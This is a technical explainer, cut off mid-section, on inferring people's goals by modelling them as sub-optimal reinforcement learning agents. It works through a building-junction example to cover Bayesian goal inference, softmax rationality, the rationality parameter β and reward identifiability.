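# Modelling people as sub-optimal reinforcement learning agents in order to infer their intentions

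## What it means to model a person as a sub-optimal agent

Inferring a person's intentions from their behaviour requires a model of how what they want leads to what they do. A widely used model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents that choose actions to maximise numerical reward over time. It treats the person as an agent of this kind who does not always pick the best action. Robotics, cognitive science, econometrics and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act on what people want) all have versions of this model, often with different names and notation.

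### The person at the junction

A person at a junction inside a building is heading for either the kitchen or the exit, and an observer who can see them does not know which. The person receives a reward of −1 for each step until they arrive. Turning left leads to the kitchen in 3 steps and to the exit in 7. Turning right leads to the kitchen in 7 steps and to the exit in 3.

The standard way to write down such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It lists the states (here, the places where the person can stand), the actions available in each state, the chance that each action leads to each next state, a reward, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the person got there. States don't have to be places. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) sketch golf as an MDP.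 The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, and an action is a choice of club and shot. Every shot has a reward of −1, and difficult shots have less certain outcomes.

The reward function represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each state or action. If someone wants to get to the kitchen, each step has a reward of −1 until they arrive, and 0 after that. The same function describes someone who wants to leave if the exit replaces the kitchen. A goal is therefore a special case of a reward function, in which reaching a single state of affairs ends the penalties.

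A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state: "at the junction, go left nine times in ten" is part of one. To compare actions, the model uses the action value, or Q-value, which is the total reward the person can expect from taking an action now and following some stated policy afterwards. If the person walks the shortest way after the first turn, then for a kitchen-seeker left has a value of −3 and right a value of −7. For an exit-seeker the two numbers change places. The general formula, for a person who acts as well as possible after the first action, is

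$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The first term is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. The second is the value of the best continuation, averaged over the states *s′* to which the action might lead, with *T* giving the chance of each. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks whatever comes later. At γ = 1 delay makes no difference and the values are the −3 and −7 above. At γ = 0.9 each further step counts for a tenth less than the one before, so the short route has a value of −2.71 and the long one about −5.22. Left is still better for the kitchen-seeker, but by 2.5 instead of 4. (Economists usually write β for the discount factor. In robotics and psychology β mostly stands for something else, the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably a person picks the better action.)

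Now the observer can reason backwards with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) = \frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g} P(\text{action} \mid g)\,P(g)}$$

The probability of each goal, given the observed action, is how probable the goal seemed beforehand (the prior) multiplied by how probable the action would be if that were the goal (the likelihood), rescaled so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to one.

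A model of real pedestrians has to allow for error. If it assumed that people never err, someone heading for the kitchen would always turn left and someone heading for the exit never would, so a single left turn would reveal the goal. But people sometimes take a step to the left, stop, and turn round. A perfect agent would not do that for either goal, so both likelihoods would be zero and Bayes' rule would divide by zero.

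Suppose a person with either goal takes the shorter way nine times in ten. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, a left turn raises the probability that the person is going to the kitchen to 90%. If it is five o'clock and four people in five are going home, that probability starts at 20%, and the same left turn raises it only to 69% (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08)). The nine-in-ten figure is assumed here, but in practice it usually comes from the softmax rule, which turns differences in action value into probabilities.

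How much an observer can infer also depends on which steps they watch. In the corridor before the junction, both kinds of person walk straight ahead, so their steps there don't help tell them apart. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) calls the places where the policies for different goals differ "critical decision points". It describes a robot that starts by treating every goal as equally likely and updates those probabilities after each action it observes.

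"Sub-optimal" here means sub-optimal by the person's own reward function. Under this model, taking a wrong turn on the way to get coffee is an error, but wanting coffee at midnight is not.

### No claim about trial and error

Modelling a person as a reinforcement learning agent means assuming only that their choices look like those of an agent that maximises expected reward, with some mistakes. Reinforcement learning usually means a way of training, as when a chess program plays itself repeatedly and adjusts after wins and losses. But the model doesn't assume that the person at the junction learned the way to the kitchen by trial and error.

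In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir explicitly leave open how the observed agent arrived at its policy, and mention a reinforcement learning algorithm as just one possibility. They assume that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward, that its policy stays the same over time, and that it does not explore. The model therefore fits a person badly while they are still learning by trial and error, which is odd given its name. If a new employee turns left towards the kitchen just to find out what is there, the observer will wrongly infer that they want to go to the kitchen.

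Baker and colleagues propose that people understand one another by running their own planning process in reverse. This is a hypothesis about the observer's mind, and an engineer can use the same mathematics to build a software observer without assuming the hypothesis is true.

### Inferring a reward versus copying behaviour

This machinery is necessary because copying what people do is not enough. Imitation learning copies people by learning to predict actions from states in recorded state-action pairs, without assuming the actions were good. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same records to infer a reward function.

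Imitating a person and inferring their goal can lead to different predictions when the surroundings change. Suppose an observer has watched a person turn left for the kitchen on fifty mornings, and then builders move the kitchen so that the shorter route is to the right. An imitator trained on those mornings still predicts left, while an observer who inferred that the person wants to reach the kitchen works out the new best route and predicts right. Ramachandran and Amir argue for learning rewards on these grounds, because a reward function is a compact description of the task that carries over to new surroundings, where it can be used to compute a new policy.

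*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, explains that economists have the same reason for wanting to know preferences and not just habits. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour could not directly show what a cut would do. Economists instead inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. Rawat and Rust believe the largest published application of IRL is in Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

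Copying has a further problem for an assistant or a robot, because a machine that repeats what a person does may not help them. A robot that imitated a person's walk to the kitchen would only get itself to the kitchen. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that learns from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee. The robot should not come to want coffee itself. It should learn the person's reward function and help the person maximise it. Shared-control systems, in which a user steers and software assists, work on this principle. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that keeps a probability for each place the user might be aiming at, and raises it when the user's input points that way. Its designers calibrated the error model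 on 1,968 cursor movements with known targets.

Alignment researchers have a more ambitious reason for modelling people's mistakes. As the alignment researcher Paul Christiano observes, an AI system that copies people perfectly performs only as well as they do. To do better on a person's behalf, the system needs a model of the person's mistakes so that it can tell which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair", but doubts that anyone has a good one. On this view, people are not rational agents with some noise added, and simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one point to another, but probably not for designing a city. Finding the kitchen is also a very narrow task, so the junction example can make the method look easier than it would be in broader domains.

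The two approaches can also be combined. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, 2026) learns a separate policy for each candidate goal from demonstrations, which may be imperfect, and then checks which policy best fits a new, partial path. When the behaviour contained a systematic bias, this raised the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) by more than 0.5. However, this method needs demonstrations for every candidate goal, whereas a planning model can predict what an exit-seeker would do before anyone has seen one.

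### Where the model came from

The philosophical precursor is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes as a method of prediction. The predictor treats something as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want. The prediction is that it will act to further its wants in light of its beliefs. Dennett advises assuming perfect rationality at first and lowering the estimate wherever the case calls for it. The result is already a sub-optimal agent, but Dennett sets aside the question of how to make these revisions, which much of the later technical work tries to answer.

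Dennett's recipe predicts actions from wants, and economists were by then learning to infer wants from actions. Rawat and Rust trace the economists' work to Daniel McFadden's 1973 study of single choices, which Rust extended in 1987 to sequences of choices with future consequences. Computer scientists came to the problem separately. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) tried to recover a reward function from observed behaviour, which they assumed was optimal. They found that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy. If every state is worth zero, for instance, every walk through the building is optimal. They therefore proposed rules of thumb for picking one reward function.

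In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir kept the whole set of reward functions and assigned probabilities to them. Their method starts from a prior over reward functions and treats each action as evidence. It assumes that the expert is more likely, but not certain, to choose actions with higher Q-values, so the expert no longer has to be infallible. They tested it on two kinds of simulated agent, one whose training they stopped before it reached the best policy and one that planned over slightly too few steps. Their method recovered rewards much closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, but people may go wrong in ways these agents did not.

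Cognitive scientists then used the same mathematics to explain how people interpret each other's behaviour. Baker and colleagues describe their "inverse planning" as Dennett's principle of rationality run in reverse. They also drew on studies in which babies of six to twelve months watched simple shapes move. The babies seemed to expect efficient movement towards a goal, and could infer any one of the surroundings, the action and the goal from the other two.

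Few new error models have appeared since. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms assume that the person is perfectly optimal, follows the softmax rule, or follows a closely related rule called maximum causal entropy.

### Five assumptions behind one right turn

Suppose the person at the junction turns right, and the observer, who started with even odds, becomes 90% confident that they are leaving. This conclusion depends on five assumptions, each of which could be false without changing how the right turn looks.

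1. The person has a stable reward function. They may instead have set off for the exit and be about to remember the coffee. Ramachandran and Amir's unchanging policy leaves no room for this, though Baker and colleagues also tried a variant in which goals can switch along the way.
2. The person knows how the world works. A kitchen-seeker who believes that the kitchen is on the right will turn right. Steinhardt and Evans, writing about the pitfalls of IRL, give the example of someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed: an observer who assumes full knowledge would infer that the person wanted a walk.
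3. The person plans over the full horizon, all the way to the end of the task. A kitchen-seeker who looks only two steps ahead sees a cost of 2 in both directions and might as well toss a coin.
4. Errors are random noise around the best action. A kitchen-seeker who always turns right out of habit makes the same error every morning, and the observer counts each one as fresh evidence. After ten right turns the odds in favour of the exit are 9 to the tenth power, or about 3.5 billion to one.
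5. The observer's list of goals contains the true one. If the person wants the printer, two steps to the right, Bayes' rule will still divide all the probability between the kitchen and the exit.

*Human irrationality* (2021) considers departures from rationality that include short-sighted planning and wrong beliefs about what actions lead to, neither of which is random noise. Researchers use the term "planner" for the whole process that turns a person's reward function into a policy, including the person's knowledge, foresight, slips and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the reward function and the planner produce together, and Armstrong and Mindermann have proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

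## How the softmax rule turns actions into evidence

The softmax rule replaces the assumed nine-in-ten figure with a formula. For a person with goal *g*, the probability of taking action *a* in state *s* is

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

The exponential turns each action value into a positive weight, and dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives probabilities that add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply the weights differ. At β = 0 every action has the same weight and the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person becomes nearly certain to choose the best action. Physicists use the same formula for the energies of particles, with β as the inverse of temperature, so researchers also call the rule Boltzmann rationality.

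At the junction only the gap between the two values matters, and for either goal it is 4. A kitchen-seeker therefore turns left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4β)), and an exit-seeker turns right with the same probability. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, a left turn raises the probability of the kitchen to 0.60 at β = 0.1, to 0.88 at β = 0.5, and to more than 0.999 at β = 2. The same left turn can be a faint hint or near-proof, depending on a number that the observer has to supply. (Nine times in ten corresponds to a β of about 0.55.)

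Unlike a fixed error rate, softmax makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. At β = 0.5, people take a wrong turn 38% of the time if it adds one step to their route, 12% of the time if it adds four, and about once in 22,000 times if it adds twenty. An action is therefore strong evidence against a goal when it would be a large mistake for someone with that goal.

### Updating after every step

An observer who watches a whole walk multiplies the likelihoods of the separate steps:

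$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_t) \propto P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

This treats slips at different steps as independent of one another once the goal is known.

Suppose the person takes one step to the left and then turns back. After the step left, the kitchen is 2 steps ahead, and the exit is 6 steps ahead, or 4 if the person goes back through the junction. At β = 0.5, someone heading for the kitchen turns back here with probability 0.27, and someone heading for the exit does so with probability 0.73. The left turn had raised the probability that the person is heading for the kitchen to 0.88, and turning back lowers it to 0.73. If the person then walks past the junction to the right, it falls to 0.27.

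An observer who assumed that people never err could not infer a goal from this walk, because it would have probability zero under both goals. Softmax gives every action a probability above zero. Even at β = 2, the walk to the left and back has a probability of about 0.018 for a kitchen-seeker and 0.0003 for an exit-seeker, so it is unlikely under either goal but still favours the kitchen. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this property important for modelling people, because people often act sub-optimally in complex tasks and a model has to give their behaviour some probability.

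### Where the exponential comes from

Many formulas would make better actions more likely, but three arguments lead to the softmax rule in particular. They rest on very different assumptions about the person.

The oldest comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, sets out the argument for action values. Suppose that the odds of choosing one action over another depend only on the gap between their values, through some function ψ. With three actions *a*, *b* and *c*, the odds of *a* over *b* times the odds of *b* over *c* must equal the odds of *a* over *c*. The gaps add up while the odds multiply, so

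$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2) = \psi(d_1 + d_2)$$

If better actions must also be more likely, only an exponential function, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β above zero, satisfies this equation. The argument requires at least three actions, because with two, any suitable increasing function of the gap works. A junction with only two options therefore isn't enough to single out softmax.

To see what the axiom rules out, suppose that a new door straight ahead leads to the kitchen in 2 steps. Someone who takes the best way nine times in ten, and otherwise picks one of the others at random, used to go left nine times as often as right. Now both are mistakes, and that person takes them equally often. Under softmax at β = 0.5, left is 7.4 times as likely as right with or without the new door. It is reasonable to want this fixed ratio from a well-designed agent, and Pitis offers the axioms as a standard for agents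 to meet. But Luce meant to describe how people choose, which is an empirical claim that the algebra cannot support.

Economists derive the same formula by assuming that people make no mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that a perfectly rational agent generally has one best action in each state, so the model cannot explain why two people in the same situation choose differently. McFadden and Rust therefore add a random "preference shock" to the value of each action. The person sees the shocks and picks the action with the highest total, but the choice looks random to an observer who does not see them. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve, also called the type 1 extreme value distribution) with scale σ, the choice probabilities are exactly softmax with β = 1/σ.

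At β = 0.5 these shocks have a standard deviation of about 2.6 steps. On this account, 12% of people heading for the exit turn left because of something the observer cannot see, perhaps a colleague to greet, that makes the detour worth four extra steps. The model also requires the shocks at each step to be independent of earlier ones. That does not fit this example very well, because someone who goes left to greet a colleague has a reason to keep going left. Rawat and Rust call both the Gumbel shape and this independence restrictive, and explain that economists adopted them largely to keep the computation manageable. Normally distributed shocks, for instance, give no such simple formula.

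The third argument, by the computer scientist Brian Ziebart, starts from the observer's limited knowledge. Suppose there are routes to the kitchen of 3, 5 and 7 steps, and the observer knows only that people take 3.85 steps on average. Many distributions fit that average, including one in which 79% of people take the shortest route, 21% take the longest and nobody takes the middle one. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out distribution that fits, because choosing any other would assume something the observer doesn't know. In this example, that distribution is 67%, 24% and 9%, from the shortest route to the longest, which is softmax with β = 0.5.

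Gleave and Toyer derive the general result. The observer records the average of each feature of the behaviour, such as steps walked or stairs climbed, and finds the highest-entropy policy that reproduces these averages. Solving this problem gives a multiplier for each average, and these multipliers are the weights of a reward function. In the example, the multiplier on steps is −0.5, which is β times the reward of −1 per step. The argument assumes that the observer has chosen the right features and measured their averages well, and it does not explain why anyone takes the long route.

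The same policy also describes a person who gets a bonus for being unpredictable, but Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They point to a more plausible account by Matějka and McKay, in which finding out which option is best takes effort, and entropy measures that effort. People who gather only as much information as is worth the effort then choose by softmax, although this result covers single choices and not sequences.

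These accounts can give exactly the same probabilities at the junction but differ on whether the person heading for the exit made a mistake by turning left. An assistant should point the person back to the right if the turn was a slip, but that correction would be a nuisance if the turn came from a preference shock, because the person knew what they were doing.

### Two kinds of value, and whole routes

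The formula leaves open which action values to use, and two models with nearly the same name differ on this. One applies softmax to the optimal values Q\*. The person may slip at this step, but the values assume that they will act perfectly from the next step onwards. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns reward functions from several types of human feedback, simulates its demonstrators this way. The other model uses the "soft" Bellman equation, which carries the randomness into the future:

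$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a)), \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The shock and entropy arguments both lead to this second model when choices come in sequence. The logarithm of the sum is a smoothed maximum, always slightly above the value of the best action. For a kitchen-seeker at the junction with β = 0.5, the smoothed maximum is −2.75, while the best action's value is −3.

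The soft value of standing at the junction is better than −3 because the equation treats every extra option as an advantage. It does not allow for future mistakes, since a person who expected to turn the wrong way 12% of the time would put the value at −3.48. Treating the extra option as an advantage makes sense under the shock account, because the longer way might turn out to have some benefit. Pitis calls the difference an option premium and shows that Luce's axiom for choices is not enough to produce it. Producing it also requires a strong axiom about how much value a set of options loses when one of them disappears. For Pitis, the choice between the two models depends on whether the agent values its own ability to choose.

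The models make different predictions. Suppose two equally short corridors lead towards the kitchen, one ending in a single door and the other in two identical doors. Softmax over optimal values predicts that half of the people going to the kitchen will take each corridor. The soft model predicts that two-thirds will take the corridor with two doors, whatever the value of β, because it in effect counts routes, but few people would choose a corridor because it has an extra door.

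Counting routes is explicit in much of robotics, where models often treat people as choosing a whole trajectory at once. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard version, in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If the outcome of every action is certain and there is no discounting, choosing whole trajectories this way is the same as following the soft model step by step. Softmax over optimal values still differs in that case, because the person can make a new mistake at every step.

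Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a corridor might always take 3 steps, while a shortcut through a door with an unreliable card reader takes 2 steps half the time and 4 the other half. Both routes average 3 steps, so a person who cares only about the expected number of steps should be indifferent. But the card reader's randomness adds to the trajectory entropy, so the model predicts that two-thirds of people will take the shortcut. Gleave and Toyer show that this entropy is the sum of one part from the person's choices and another from the surroundings. Ziebart's later method maximises only the part from the choices, called the "causal entropy", and predicts an even split. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this as removing a bonus that would otherwise attract the policy to places where a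 lot happens by chance.

### What the rationality parameter measures

β has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. A person who loses 1 for each step and has β = 0.5 behaves exactly like one who loses 0.5 for each step and has β = 1. Behaviour reveals only the product, so the observer cannot distinguish a strong preference that someone pursues carelessly from a weak one that they pursue with care. The logarithm of the odds between two actions equals β times the gap in their values, and that is all a record of choices can supply. (Some other changes to the reward function leave behaviour unchanged too.)

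The discount factor also affects the probability of each action. With γ = 0.9, the gap in value between the kitchen-seeker's two routes shrinks from 4 to 2.5, and the probability of a left turn at β = 0.5 falls from 0.88 to 0.78. A value of β estimated under one discount factor is therefore wrong under another.

The scale problem arises in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), which gives each person their own β. Its procedure first recovers each person's preference weights multiplied by β, then estimates β separately and divides it out. In general, separating β from the weights requires something whose value to the person is already fixed. In the junction example, this is the reward for taking a step, which is assumed to be −1.

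*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that the softmax rule models an inability to optimise, not learning or exploration, so a low β does not describe someone who is still learning. The paper represents a learner as someone who applies softmax to their own estimates of the values, which approach the true values over time. A new employee who is wrong about where the kitchen is can then reliably turn the wrong way. If softmax were applied to the true values, any β above zero would make the correct turn more likely.

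### Choosing β or inferring it

The simplest way to set β is to pick a constant, often 1. A better way is to estimate it by watching people whose goals are known. Suppose turning left is worth 4 more than turning right to people who have to go to the kitchen. If 88 out of 100 of them turn left, β is ln(88/12)/4, or about 0.5.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues that β should be calibrated separately for each type of feedback, since people may be more reliable when they compare two options than when they demonstrate a task. In simulations and a study with real users, fitting β to data led to better inferences about rewards than using a default value, even when people's errors were systematic and the softmax rule described them badly. The paper also found that when people act very sub-optimally, comparisons reveal more about the reward than demonstrations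 do, even at the same β.

The observer can also treat β as unknown and infer it together with the goal. Suppose an observer considers β = 0.1 and β = 2 equally likely, and the kitchen and the exit equally likely as goals. A single left turn gives no evidence about β, because half of all people would turn left under either value. But if the person then turns back and walks away from the kitchen, the low value becomes 27 times as probable as the high one, because people with a high β rarely turn back, whichever goal they have. The observer now gives a 57% probability that the person wants the kitchen, whereas an observer who had fixed β at 2 would give 98%.

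In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model instead of as a trait of the person. Someone who walks around a coffee spill that the robot cannot see is acting sensibly, but looks irrational under a model that omits the spill. The robot updates its probabilities for about ten values of β after each observed movement, giving older movements less weight. When lower values of β become more likely, the predicted positions of the person spread out and the robot leaves more room.

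They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone that had to cross the same space. When people walked straight to a goal on the drone's list, inferring β made little difference compared with fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When people had to avoid the unseen spill, the drone that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance, did not come as close to the person as the fixed-β versions, and still arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the list, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that inferred β was several seconds faster. The drone can therefore become cautious without identifying what is wrong with its model. However, a low β does not distinguish between a person avoiding a spill, heading for an unlisted goal or looking for their keys.

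In these tests the person did not react to the drone, and the method was too slow to follow many people at once. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) address the speed problem in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their robot keeps a probability for each combination of goal and β, using three values of β (0.1, 0.5 and 1.5), and predicts people's movements by simulating many possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor. It makes 125 predictions a second, about 300 times as fast as comparable methods on an ordinary processor. They demonstrated the robot moving among several people with different goals.

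### Varying β with the expected bias

A single β for each person still treats all of that person's choices as equally reliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) give every choice its own β in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Researchers usually model these choices with a two-option softmax, so the probability of preferring one answer depends on β times the difference in reward between the two answers.

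Their method has another language model estimate the probability *D* that the preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as the gambler's fallacy. It then sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k(\theta - D))}$$

where θ is the threshold at which distrust sets in and *k* controls how abruptly it does so. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, while one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02 and hardly affects the result. The estimate concerns the answer that the person chose, not the question. Someone who avoids the trap in a tricky question therefore keeps their full weight.

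Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions that tend to provoke known biases, with training data in which the biased answer won three times out of four. The trained model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. With a fixed β, the figure fell to about 1.7%, and it was almost the same for all four fixed values they tried. We would expect this from the scale problem, because using one β for every comparison mostly rescales the rewards, so the model still learns to favour the biased answer that won most of the comparisons.

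The improvement depends heavily on how well the language model detects the biases. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the model recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types on which it did little better than chance. The biased preferences were also synthetic, so the result does not show how well the method would work with real people, whose biases are harder to label.

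Lowering β makes the observer ignore a choice, but never makes the observer treat it as evidence of the opposite preference. If everyone falls for the same trap, ignoring their answers leaves no evidence about what they would have preferred on reflection. The method also uses a language model to determine whose stated preferences count, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

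### Two identical doors

Luce's axiom leads to implausible predictions when options resemble each other. At β = 0.5, an exit-bound person goes left with probability 0.12. Suppose builders add an identical door next to the left-hand one, leading to the same corridor. Softmax gives each door its own weight, so the probability that the person goes left rises to 0.21. With eight identical doors on the left, it would be 0.52, and the model would predict that most people who want to leave the building walk away from the exit.

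The extra door also distorts the inference, even though nothing about the person has changed. With even priors, going left now raises the probability of the kitchen to only 0.81, instead of the 0.88 it reached with one left-hand door. Going right becomes stronger evidence, raising the probability of the exit to 0.93 instead of 0.88.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. Bobu and colleagues point out that it is more serious for movement than for shopping, because possible paths form a continuum in which almost every path has near-duplicates, and some regions contain many more similar paths than others. A path through a crowded region has many similarly good alternatives in the denominator of the softmax formula, so its probability is low even under the correct reward, and the observer infers too little from seeing it. The observer infers too much from a path in a sparse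 region, such as one through a narrow gap between obstacles.

Their repair divides the weight of each path by the amount of similar company it has:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\xi))}{\int s(\xi, \bar{\xi})\, d\bar{\xi}}$$

Here ξ is a path, *R* is its total reward (with β absorbed into it), and *s* is a measure of similarity that is highest for paths with identical features and decreases as the features diverge. At the junction, each left-hand door has one exact duplicate, so each gets half its former weight. Together they count as one door, and the probability of going left returns to 0.12. The model is called LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

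To test LESS, researchers asked people online to pick a path around an obstacle on a grid. Some saw one good path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% of them chose left. Others saw the same left-hand path and three similar ones on the right. Ordinary softmax predicts that the share choosing left would drop to 23%, while LESS predicts no change. The actual share was 41%, which is much closer to the LESS prediction and significantly different from the softmax one. But only 37 people saw the second set, and the small drop leaves room for some effect of the extra options. They also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

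Better predictions did not always mean better inference. In simulations, each model inferred the reward more accurately when the simulated people actually followed that model, so LESS is an improvement only to the extent that real people behave as it assumes. Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm holding a coffee mug in tasks such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. A computer cannot list every possible movement of the arm, so it compares each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. For the laptop task, conclusions from a single demonstration varied less from sample to sample under LESS when the samples contained up to 100 alternatives. With 300 or more, this advantage disappeared, and when the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, ordinary softmax was more consistent. The experiment could measure only consistency, not accuracy, because nobody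 knew the participants' true reward functions.

Another way to deal with duplicates is to separate the choice of a plan from the way a person carries it out. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, use softmax at both levels, with a different rationality parameter for each. Within a plan, β_traj sets how strongly the person favours low-cost ways of executing it. Each plan then gets an overall cost,

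$$F = -\frac{1}{\beta_{\text{traj}}} \log\, \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(-\beta_{\text{traj}}\, C)\right]$$

where *C* is the cost of one execution, the average runs over the executions that a planning program proposes, and failed executions contribute zero. The person picks a plan with probability proportional to exp(−β_plan F). A plan that works in many ways has a low overall cost, and one that depends on a single lucky grasp has a high one.

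If "go left" is the plan and the two doors are ways of executing it, the second door doesn't change the probability of going left, because *F* uses an average instead of a sum. The two parameters can also describe someone who always picks the correct corridor but wanders inside it. With only one β, the observer would have to treat this person as either careful or careless overall.

In one system, a robot watches one to three demonstrations of a task. A model that handles both images and text suggests what the person might have intended, and a planning program scores each suggestion by how rational the demonstration would have been if the person had that intention. To do this, the program works out plans the person could have followed but didn't, because a detour suggests that the person wanted something along the way only if a more direct plan was available.

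With a real robot arm, the system inferred the correct intention from a single demonstration on three of four long tasks. After three demonstrations, its plans for new scenes succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 10% without the scoring. This comparison removes the whole scoring procedure, so it does not isolate the second softmax's contribution.

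## How a reward function encodes priorities, and what it cannot encode

The action values in the softmax rule come from a reward function. At the junction, the reward has been −1 for each step until the person arrives. Even this simple reward expresses a priority, because it makes short routes better than long ones. If the reward were instead 10 for reaching the kitchen and 0 for everything else, with γ = 1, someone who wandered around the building for an hour first would receive the same total reward as someone who went straight there.

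The penalty for each step also determines whether a goal is worth the effort. Suppose someone's reward function gives 5 for coffee and −1 for each step. They will go to the kitchen if it is 3 steps away, but not if it is 7. An observer who sees them stay at their desk cannot tell whether they dislike coffee or just think it is too far.

The discount factor favours nearby rewards even when walking costs nothing. Suppose a cup of tea worth 6 is 3 steps away and a cup of coffee worth 10 is 7 steps away. At γ = 0.9 the discounted values are about 4.4 for the tea and 4.8 for the coffee, so the person goes for coffee. At γ = 0.8 they are 3.1 and 2.1, and the person has tea. Someone who picks the tea may therefore be impatient, or may not like coffee as much as the observer assumed. (A constant γ cannot describe people who change their minds just because both drinks get closer.)

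### Weights as exchange rates

Most people care about more than the length of a walk. The usual way to include other concerns is to describe each route by its features and give each feature a weight. For a walker who dislikes busy roads, the total reward of a route might be

$$R = -(\text{minutes}) - w \times (\text{busy crossings})$$

Suppose the direct route has one busy crossing, and the walker accepts a 3-minute detour to avoid it but refuses a 6-minute one. Then *w*, the number of minutes that avoiding the crossing is worth to them, lies between 3 and 6. Their response to a 4.5-minute detour would halve this range.

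The weight *w* is an exchange rate between crossings and minutes, so its size can't be interpreted without the units. If the observer measured time in seconds, the same walker's *w* would be between 180 and 360, even though the walker cared no more about crossings.

Each additional feature adds another unknown weight. If the walker dislikes each flight of stairs as much as *v* extra minutes, and climbs two flights to avoid the crossing on a route of the same length, then *w* must be greater than 2*v*. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) fits weights using inequalities like this one. Each answer to a question about preferences rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary, and the questions continue until the remaining region is small.

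These boundaries are sharp only if the walker never errs. If the walker chooses by softmax with β = 0.5 per minute, someone with *w* = 2 should refuse the 3-minute detour but still accepts it 38% of the time, compared with 68% for someone with *w* = 4.5. One acceptance therefore favours the higher weight by less than two to one, and the observer needs many choices to estimate *w* precisely.

The weighted sum also penalises a second crossing exactly as much as the first. If that is wrong, the observer can add a feature for "at least one crossing" and keep the sum. Ng and Russell defended linear rewards partly because the features can be as complicated as necessary, but someone has to think of those features.

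### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even unlimited data on someone's behaviour would fit several reward functions. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the behaviour of a person who always takes the best action, and for a softmax chooser a change in β can cancel the effect. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves behaviour unchanged if the task goes on forever or always lasts equally long, because every policy gains the same amount.

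At the junction, however, the task ends when the person arrives. Adding 1 to the reward for each step would cancel the step penalty, so the person would have no reason to hurry. Adding 2 would make each step rewarding, so the person would get the most reward by wandering forever.

A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* like this:

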